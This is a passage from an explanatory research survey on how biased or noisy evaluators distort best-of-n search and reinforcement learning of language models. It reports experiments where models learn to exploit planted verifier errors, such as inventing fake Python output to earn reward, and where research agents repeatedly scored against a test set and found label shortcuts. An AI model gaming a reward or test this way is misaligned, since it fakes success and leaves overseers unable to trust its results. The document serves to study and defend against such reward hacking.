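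The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which fitted much worse, but they are less decisive about the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well without noise and slightly better with it. The fits also test only the data half of the law, because the researchers chose the best number of candidates separately for each proxy. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from two up to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts, and spreading the same number of comparisons differently across prompts might give a different curve.

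Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons can then support about ten times as many candidates, but the benefit is small. If p is 1%, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit from 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations.

The publisher can't work out from the law alone when to stop adding candidates. With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit on the gain stops rising at about 16,000 candidates. But Aouad and colleagues also prove a minimum gain for a well-designed proxy and dataset, and this stops rising at about 20 candidates. The best number could be anywhere in that range, and nobody can observe p directly. In their theory, the gain from an ideal proxy levels off past the best number but doesn't fall. With a real proxy, extra candidates can make the result worse, so the publisher would still need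 to measure how the gain changes as candidates are added.

### Predicting searches that nobody has run

The simplest surrogate for a search is a formula. The normal selection formula is one, and *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets up another. A model draws k numerical predictions, and a judge scores each by its squared distance from the judge's own target, which can differ from the true answer. Closer predictions score higher, and the system picks one prediction, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. With many predictions and a strong preference for high scores, the chosen prediction ends up at the judge's target, so its squared error equals the squared distance between that target and the true answer. If the predictions are centred on the true answer, such a search beats a random pick only when the judge's target is less than one standard deviation of the predictions away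 from the true answer.

Real searches are rarely simple enough for a formula. The alternative is an emulator, a statistical model that is fitted to a few dozen runs and predicts the results of others. Suppose the publisher wants to know how any length bonus from 0 to 1 point per hundred words would affect the final answer of its ten-round search, with 100 drafts per round. It runs the search with bonuses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using the same eight random seeds for each, and a doctor rates the 40 final answers. The publisher then fits a quadratic curve to the ratings.

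The table compares that curve with the exact averages for this example. Using exact averages removes random variation between runs, so the differences show the error due to the curve's shape.

| Bonus per hundred words | Tried? | Exact average gain in true value | Emulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| 0.35 | no | 21.4 | 21.3 |
| 0.5 | yes | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 1.0 | yes | 16.7 | 16.6 |
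| 2.0 | no | 10.9 | 3.5 |

The emulator is accurate between the settings that the publisher tried but can be badly wrong outside them, as the last row shows. A Gaussian process, the most common type of emulator, gives wider error ranges further from the runs it was fitted to, but these ranges also depend on assumptions about the curve.

Chance differences between runs add further error. Under the assumptions used for the paired searches, the emulator's estimate of the loss from a half-point bonus is 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. Sixteen matched pairs (32 runs) gave a standard error of 0.5, but only for that one bonus, while the emulator's 40 runs cover the whole range of bonuses.

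The publisher might save money by fitting the emulator to smaller searches, but then it also needs to allow for the difference between small and full-size ones. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out the standard method in a 2001 paper on computer models of physical systems. They separate the emulator's uncertainty about runs that nobody has made from the discrepancy between the computer model and reality. If small searches take the place of the computer model, and full-size searches the place of reality, the equation is

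full-size result = ρ × (emulator's prediction for a small search) + δ + random variation

The multiplier ρ adjusts for scale, and the discrepancy δ, which can vary with the bonus, accounts for the remaining difference. With ten drafts per round instead of 100, every gain in the normal case shrinks by the same factor, so ρ is 1.63 and δ is zero. The faulty phrase would break this pattern because it has about a 10% chance of appearing in a small search and a 63% chance in a full one.

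To estimate δ, the publisher has to run some full-size searches and compare the results with the scaled predictions. If ρ is known and δ is constant, six full-size runs would estimate δ with a standard error of about 0.8 points. They would give little information about how δ varies with the bonus.

Smooth emulators also fail when a small change in the bias replaces one winner with a very different one. In the first shortlist of six answers, the winner's true value is 92.0 for any bonus below 0.2 and 91.0 just above it. A straight line between runs at 0 and 0.25 would predict 91.2 at a bonus of 0.19, but no answer on the list has that value. The publisher doesn't need an emulator for a stored pool like this, because it can calculate the tipping points exactly. Averages over many questions are easier to emulate because each question has its tipping points in different places.

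The results of an evolutionary search can also change abruptly. Runs that find the faulty phrase may produce poor answers while the others produce good ones, so an average over all runs describes neither group. The publisher would do better to fit one model for the chance of finding the phrase and separate models for answer quality in each group. Plotting the individual runs rather than their averages should show whether there are two groups.

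### Correcting a surrogate with a few trusted ratings

A language model can rate every draft in a pool cheaply, but treating its ratings as if they came from a doctor is invalid, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes, and produces too many false findings. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a correction that uses a small set of trusted ratings to measure the surrogate's error. For an average, the estimate is

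(average surrogate score over all N candidates) + (average of trusted rating minus surrogate score, over the n candidates with both)

Suppose a surrogate gives 10,000 drafts an average of 73.5 out of 100, and a doctor rates a random 100 of them. On those 100, the surrogate's average is 74.0 and the doctor's is 70.5, so the correction is −3.5 and the estimate for the pool is 70.0. If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is about 0.5. The doctor's 100 ratings alone would give a standard error of 1.0, and the doctor would have to rate about 385 drafts to match the precision of the combined estimate.

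The method corrects for the surrogate's bias, but a surrogate that correlates weakly with the doctor makes the estimate noisier. If the correlation were only 0.3, the standard error would be 1.2, which is worse than ignoring the surrogate. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the surrogate a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. In this example, the best weight is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 0.95.

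If the publisher has to train the surrogate on the doctor's ratings, it can't use the same ratings in the usual way to measure the surrogate's error, because the surrogate has already adapted to them. It could set some ratings aside for this, but *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that uses all of them and gives more precise and more stable results than setting some aside.

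These corrections apply only to drafts like those in the rated sample, and a random sample contains few of the exceptional drafts that the search selects. In the earlier pool of 10,000, the scores are right on average, so a random sample would lead to a correction of about zero, and the winner's score would still be 1.58 points too high. A random sample of 100 drafts has a 1% chance of including the winner and about a 10% chance of including any of the top ten.

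Tests on isolated pairs can mislead for a similar reason. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents and found that they picked a verified answer less often when it appeared with four to seven flawed answers than when it appeared with only one. Some of this drop is expected, because a judge that is right in 90% of separate comparisons would prefer the verified answer to all of five flawed ones only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

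The publisher can instead take a random sample of winners. Suppose it runs best-of-n on 2,000 questions and records two winners for each, one chosen by the raw scores and one by the scores corrected for length. The surrogate rates the length-corrected winners 0.6 points higher on average. For 100 random questions, a doctor rates both winners without knowing which is which. On those questions, the surrogate's average difference is 0.5 points and the doctor's is 0.9. Adding this 0.4-point gap to the surrogate's 0.6 gives an estimated loss of 1.0 points. If the gap between the doctor's difference and the surrogate's has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the estimate's standard error is about 0.2 points.

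The surrogate may do better if it compares the two winners directly. When Landesberg had a judge choose between two answers instead of scoring them separately, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, the correction works only for answers that already exist. *PERRY* (2025) makes this point about prediction-powered inference in general, and develops a separate method for cases where a model has to generate the samples as well as label them.

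### When the surrogate shares the evaluator's bias

The surrogate in the last example underestimated the loss, as it would if it also favoured long answers. Even a weak shared bias can hide the whole loss. In the pool of 10,000, the half-point length bonus lowers the winner's true value by 0.30 points and adds 157 words. If a surrogate added only 0.19 points per hundred words, those extra words would raise the winner's score by 0.30 points and cancel the loss. If it had the grader's full bias, its scores would show an improvement of almost half a point.

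Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study in which a model trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the gold judge. Those answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. When the gold judge is fooled too, the gap between the proxy and the gold model no longer measures the harm.

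A larger model from the same family as the judge is an especially weak check. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model, each chose among several answers to a question. According to a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, the chosen answers were on average 7.8 points better than a single answer when there were four candidates, and 17.2 points better when there were 40. Some of this gain could come from preferences that the two GPT-OSS models share. If so, the gain from GPT-OSS-20B's choices should be larger when GPT-OSS-120B rates the answers than when humans do.

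Early attempts to prevent overoptimisation used ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models and tried three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed. For best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these wrong labels, taking the average still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods prevented it.

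All five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in their random seeds. Taking the lowest score works if at least one proxy doesn't overrate a bad answer, but if the training data taught all five to favour length, the lowest score will favour it too. The wrong labels in the experiment were random, so much of the benefit probably came from errors that differed between proxies. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in another 2023 paper that reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

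Judges from different companies might seem more independent. But Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a finding that nine leading judges carry about two effective votes. The source is Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, their effective number is

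k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the effective number of judges is 2.18. Adding more similar judges can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, and even their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Some questions were ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable alternative readings. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the effective number was also about two on RewardBench, which has clearer right answers.

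Kohli's judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. They were correct about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together are equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Five small open-weight models were correct only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small one was only 0.07.

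The correlation figure for the leading models may be too high. At 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, each judge makes only about 32 errors, and wherever the benchmark's own label is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge also made independent errors on 4% of the pairs, the apparent correlation between judges' errors would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation in a panel of small models, but those models make so many errors of their own that the result is weak evidence about the most accurate judges.

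A mixed panel of six leading and five small models had an effective number of 3.83 but was slightly less accurate on RewardBench than the three leading models alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%. So the most accurate judge may not be the best check on another judge. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of judges shares an error, the average correlation between judges can fall even as the majority verdict becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the judges share.

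Software offers a more independent check. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had several families of judges rate the same 1,920 programs and used unit tests to determine which programs were correct. Judges from more than one family gave inflated scores to the program chosen as the best of 16. Whether a judge overrated or underrated these winners depended on whether its instructions were lenient or strict. Asking judges to commit to their own solution first improved the ratings from models that could solve the task, but worsened those from a small model that couldn't.

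Where no such tests exist, the publisher can use doctors' ratings to look for errors that the grader and the surrogate share. It can subtract one doctor's ratings from the grader's scores and a second doctor's ratings from the surrogate's scores, then correlate the two sets of differences. This works only if the doctors' own errors are independent. Two doctors are needed because any random error in a single doctor's ratings would enter both sets. If the grader, the surrogate and that doctor all had independent random errors of the same size, the correlation would be 0.5 even though the two models shared no errors.

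To test for a length bias, the publisher can fit a line through the surrogate's errors and the winners' lengths. Subtracting the doctor's ratings removes true value from the surrogate's scores, so this slope doesn't mix bias with quality as the earlier one did. With 100 winners, lengths that vary by 100 words and errors that vary by one point, its standard error is 0.1 points per hundred words. A bias of 0.19, enough to hide the entire loss in the pool of 10,000, would be less than two standard errors from zero, so finding no clear bias is a poor reason to trust the surrogate without correction. The doctor's ratings are more useful for correcting the estimated loss directly, which works whether or not the publisher can identify the bias.

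## What happens when a known error is planted in the reward signal?

On some tasks a computer can check every answer exactly, whereas a doctor can't rate enough answers to reveal every error that a grader and its surrogate share. Researchers can use such a task to train one copy of a model with an always-correct verifier (an evaluator that accepts or rejects each answer) and another copy with the same verifier altered to make one known error. They can measure both copies' true accuracy throughout training. Because nothing else differs between the runs, any difference beyond chance is an effect of the planted error. Planting different errors one at a time shows how sensitive the training is to each.

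### One arithmetic task, many errors

Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions, and the verifier scored each answer 1 or 0. Both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier.

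Some planted errors were false positives, which reward wrong answers. The verifier accepted one of the following:

- a random 20% or 50% of wrong answers
- wrong answers within a set distance of the correct value
- any answer containing a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python"

Others were false negatives, which deny reward to correct answers. The verifier rejected one of the following:

- a random 20% or 50% of correct answers
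- correct answers that used a common mathematical notation, or those that lacked it
- correct answers written in English

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes. Training is ideal when the verifier makes almost no errors. It is delayed when accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level. It reaches a plateau when accuracy improves but levels off well below the ideal run, and it collapses when accuracy eventually falls, often to near zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

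| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
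| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

OLMo's run with random rejections was still 13.5 points short when training ended, so "delay" understates the effect there. Otherwise, the outcomes were the same across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same pattern.

False negatives did little lasting damage because a model can avoid them by changing how it writes, without becoming less accurate. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose.

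False positives are different because a model can earn the reward without solving the problem. When the verifier rewarded "Certainly", the models began with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word and earned a 1, the models had little left to learn from, because GRPO and its variants learn only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. When the verifier rewarded "python", the models wrote what looked like a Python program and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. This also earned the reward, so they did it more often and accuracy fell.

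A model whose accuracy has plateaued can still solve many questions that it often gets wrong on a single attempt. The Qwen model trained on "Certainly" found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The gap was larger for OLMo, which reached 82.6% after training on "Certainly" and 96.2% after clean training. The Qwen model had mainly become less reliable on a single attempt, so a search with a correct verifier could still pick out its right answers.

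### Which triggers cause a collapse?

"Certainly" and "python" are triggers, features that set off the verifier's error. To explain why one did so much more damage than the other, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers containing each trigger were before training. An answer's true advantage is the GRPO training signal it would get from a correct verifier. A trigger's conditional advantage is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it.

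If all questions are equally hard and groups are large, this simplifies to

conditional advantage = (p_t − p) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the accuracy of all answers and p_t is the accuracy of those with the trigger. Suppose 20% of all answers are correct, so the denominator is 0.4. A trigger whose answers are correct 30% of the time has a conditional advantage of 0.25. If they are correct only 15% of the time, it is −0.125.

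Egashira and colleagues then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They give four examples:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |

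Egashira and colleagues treat a phrase's conditional advantage and its initial frequency as separate factors. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, while less frequent ones died out. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau, whether they were frequent or not. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026, summarise the finding differently, saying that the drop in accuracy follows the product of the two factors. But ranking the four phrases by that product doesn't rank them by harm, because the phrase with the second-lowest product did the least harm.

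The product equals the covariance between true value and the presence of the trigger, divided by the standard deviation of true value. In soft selection, that covariance determines how a small bonus changes average quality. But the planted bonus was large, and both accuracy and the trigger's frequency changed over hundreds of training steps.

The trigger's frequency probably matters because the trigger competes with correct methods. At first, an answer with the trigger always earns the reward, while other answers earn it about a fifth of the time, so the trigger spreads. Correct methods spread too, and once most ordinary answers are correct, the trigger adds little reward. A frequent trigger can become dominant before then.

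Runs with a less reliable trigger fit this account. When "python" earned the false reward half the time, training was close to ideal. When it did so 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that is calculated with the correct verifier, so it doesn't depend on how often the error occurs.

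These results can be used to sort triggers into rough groups but not to predict final accuracy. Each phrase had only one run, and a time limit ended 18 of the runs early. Every phrase appeared in 5–15% of the initial answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about a trigger found in one answer in a thousand.

The effect of a planted error also depends on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word had no effect. Accepting near misses had caused only a plateau in the other models, but in this one it caused a collapse at every tolerance tested except the tightest, 0.01%.

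In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. This mostly caused delays, because the models had difficulty hitting the range reliably. The most harmful narrow range was around the length that clean training produced. A length bonus like the publisher's may be easier to exploit, because every extra word increases the reward and there is no range to hit.

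Occasional use of the correct verifier reduced the damage. Using it at one step in ten meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every other step. In most of these runs, the model kept using the trigger but combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer equally, so the model learned only from the correct verifier. A doctor replacing the correct verifier at one step in ten would have to rate 12,800 answers over the 500 steps.

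### How a lower error rate can do more harm

In the near-miss runs, the verifier accepted wrong answers on both sides of the correct value, and accuracy plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side. This stricter verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, and could collapse.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's answers scatter around the value it aims for with a standard deviation of 5%, and the verifier accepts errors of up to 10%.

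| Model aims for | Reward rate, errors allowed on both sides | Reward rate, only overestimates allowed |
|---|---|---|
| the correct value | 95% | 48% |
| 5% too high | 84% | 68% |

A model earns the most reward by aiming for the correct value when the verifier accepts both overestimates and underestimates. If the verifier accepts only overestimates, aiming too high earns more, so training teaches the model to overestimate. This effect can't be detected from an error rate measured before training.

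### Random errors and the factor J

Random errors are easier to predict because they depend only on whether an answer is correct. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

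Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how J affects GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves the average gap between right and wrong answers at J, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the gap J/σ. If half of the answers are correct and the verifier makes both kinds of error 20% of the time, J is 0.6 and σ is 0.5, so the gap is 1.2, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. The theory predicts that accuracy rises when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero, and falls when J is negative. As long as J is positive and there is no penalty on drift, noise should affect only how fast the model learns.

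Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems, with five runs for each setting. Accuracy started at 12.8%.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up.

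σ may explain part of the difference in results between the two settings with J = 0.3. When most answers are wrong and the verifier accepts no wrong answers, a rewarded answer stands out in its group. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 when all are false positives. The real difference is smaller than the difference between these ratios because this experiment used only eight answers per group, so many groups contain no rewarded answer and give no signal.

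J also predicts the direction of learning in several of the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions gives J = 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, although J was 0.4. The errors applied to whole questions, so J was −1 on the reversed questions and 1 on the others, and 0.4 is the average. That makes the formula less applicable, but it doesn't explain why Qwen improved and Llama collapsed.

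J also doesn't reliably predict how large the loss will be. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write programs while varying the rates of false positives and false negatives. The best average test score was 0.892 with both rates at 5% (J = 0.9) and 0.896 with 5% false positives and 50% false negatives (J = 0.45). These are the best scores reached at any point in single runs, so they don't show how long training took to reach them, and they partly reflect luck. Gupta and Joshi report another result from the same work: reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2.

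A penalty on drift from the starting model also changes the prediction. Rad and colleagues calculate that training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model. Noise reduces J, which weakens the reward's pull and lowers the final accuracy, and longer training doesn't fix this.

Some models improve even when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have seen the benchmark's questions before, or a detail of the training algorithm may have strengthened behaviors the model already had. Either could make a planted error look harmless, so experiments need newly generated questions, like those in the arithmetic task,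 and more than one family of models.

J's predictions fail most clearly when the errors are systematic. The planted words caused no false negatives, so J was 1 − FPR, which can't fall below zero. The theory therefore predicts slower learning or none, yet the "python" runs lost almost all their accuracy. The derivation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, but with "python", the verifier accepted only the wrong answers that contained the word. A model that writes more code to earn this reward does less ordinary arithmetic, so it loses the correct answers it would have reached that way.

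### When the biased answers are also better

An evaluator can also acquire a bias from the candidates it learns from. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a link between quality and an irrelevant property by training Qwen2.5-7B so that, on some prompts, its good answers repeatedly mentioned "AI" and its poor answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model in the usual way, pairing the best and worst answers to each prompt.

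When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the training pairs, the better answer often contained the word, and the labels recorded only which answer was preferred. The resulting reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. Best-of-16 selection with this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 20% to 60%, and reinforcement learning raised it from 19% to nearly 100%.

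Hahm and colleagues then varied the link between the word and quality. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better, their share rose from 11.0% with one candidate to 33.2% with 16. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share didn't rise. The training pairs explain the difference:

| Link with quality | Only the better answer has "AI" | Only the worse answer has "AI" |
|---|---|---|
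| weak | 22.56% of pairs | 0.66% of pairs |
| negligible | 5.74% of pairs | 9.21% of pairs |

The weak correlation was small but very consistent. When only one answer in a pair had the word, that answer won 97% of the time. A property only slightly more common in better answers than in worse ones would give the reward model a much weaker training signal, and the experiment doesn't show how much a search would amplify it. In the negligible case, the word was somewhat more common in the worse answer, so that case didn't test exactly zero correlation.

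Four independent reward models selected answers containing "AI" more often as the number of candidates grew, even though all four preferred answers without the word when comparing similar ones. When better answers tend to have a property, answers with that property score higher on average, so selection favours it even if the evaluator gives it no bonus. The publisher can't remove this effect by correcting the evaluator. It would need candidates in which the property and quality vary separately, such as good answers without the word.

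To isolate the effect of the reward model's bias, Hahm and colleagues trained two models without the planted link, using reward models that had learned from the biased pairs. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The learned bias therefore had an effect by itself, but a much smaller one than in the main experiment. Hahm and colleagues created the link deliberately, and they leave open whether links this strong arise in ordinary training.

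### From planted errors to natural ones

Natural errors in a reward signal can do less harm than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a collection of small programming tasks with about three tests each, which accept some wrong programs. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 tasks with each set of tests, using five random seeds and 400 steps. Training with the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the extended tests. A loss of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data.

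About half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang audited had real bugs, so the original tests rewarded mistakes. But the false positives didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. A likely reason is that each task's tests missed different bugs, so, unlike writing "python", no single habit earned a false reward on every task. The result covers only small models, short programs and a few hundred training steps.

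Another advantage of planted triggers is that the experimenter knows where to look. For natural triggers, Zhang's work offers a partial substitute when a stricter check exists. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Tasks with more of these programs also produced more false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). This method can find errors that the untrained model already triggers, but it would miss a trigger that appears only during training.

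Real evaluators also have several faults at once, and the effects of those faults don't simply add up. Qwen plateaued under the "Certainly" error alone, but when Egashira and colleagues added the rule against English, its learning was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing the trigger. OLMo collapsed under the same combination.

There is little evidence from other settings. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, most involve mathematics, and few use models above 32 billion parameters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is one exception to the focus on exact answers. It treats a language-model judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, much like V + bA + e. According to Gupta and Joshi, models learned to exploit six of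 the eight biases planted in such a judge, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A 50-step trial would therefore have missed all six. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit.

The publisher can plant an error in its own search without knowing the grader's natural faults. It could add a bonus for a harmless phrase that appears in about one draft in a hundred, then count the rounds until most drafts contain it. If that happens by the fifth round, a natural fault of similar size and frequency could spread as widely in a ten-round search. If the phrase never spreads, that is only weak evidence that a natural fault won't, because a natural fault may give a larger bonus or reward something the drafting model produces more often.

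## How much did evaluator bias shape the results of large real searches?

When researchers plant an error in an evaluator, they can measure its effect by comparing each run with one that lacks the error. They can't do this for a real search, because nobody has an unbiased version of its evaluator. The closest substitute is a held-out evaluator, one that the search never optimised against. If the winning candidate scores much worse on it, part of the original score probably came from something other than true value.

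The size of the drop depends on how much bias the two evaluators share. Regrading the winner of the publisher's 10,000 drafts with the same grader removed the luck from its score but none of the length bonus. A second grader with half the length bias would remove half the bonus, and a doctor with no length bias would remove all of it.

Researchers have checked several large searches in this way. Two of the studies come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with a weak model's labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that make models more honest and harder to manipulate, among other goals. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer searched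 for rewards that help a simple agent learn. In drug discovery, *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) followed a computer search through 1.7 billion molecules with laboratory tests.

| Search | Size | What it optimised | What checked the winners | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 9 agents, 800 hours | score on a chat test set | maths and coding data; a production model | one method worked on both datasets, another only on maths; no clear gain in production |
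| Chen and colleagues | 1,601 methods, 10 problems | 3–5 benchmarks per problem | a held-out benchmark; simulated conversations | some gain on all 10 held-out benchmarks and in nearly all the conversations |
| Metoyer | 240 rewards | learning on two tasks | new runs; a new task; a new shortcut | lower scores for the evolutionary finalists; a gain on the new task; failure with the shortcut |
| *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* | 1.7 billion molecules | docking score | laboratory tests of 1,521 molecules | twice the hit rate of a smaller search |

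### Agents with unlimited access to their score

Wen and colleagues chose a problem like one people may face when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A model with 4 billion parameters has to learn to judge which of two chat answers is better, using the imperfect judgements of a model with 0.5 billion. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap in accuracy between the small model and the large model trained on correct labels. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

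Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings. They reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation of models.

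In a loop like this, luck on the test questions behaves like a bias. The questions never change, so a model that happens to suit them keeps its advantage every time it is scored, and models trained from it can inherit some of that advantage. As a rough calculation, suppose the test set has 2,000 questions, the agents try 1,000 equally good methods that are right 80% of the time, and the gap between the weak and strong models is 20 points. The highest-scoring method would then look 2.9 points more accurate than it is, which adds about 0.14 to its score, a fifth of the agents' lead over the researchers. Building repeatedly on the luckiest models could add more.

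Transfer to other data is better evidence that the gain was real, because a method that did well on chat questions by luck would have no advantage on mathematics. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to datasets of mathematical answers and computer programs, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relies on what the strong model can do before any training, and that model was much weaker on code.

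These two datasets had their own faults. When agents worked on them directly, they found ways to predict the labels without solving the problem that the researchers had set:

- In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a question was often the correct one.
- In coding, agents could group the programs by which language model had written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others.
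- Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which made both the weak and the strong model unnecessary.

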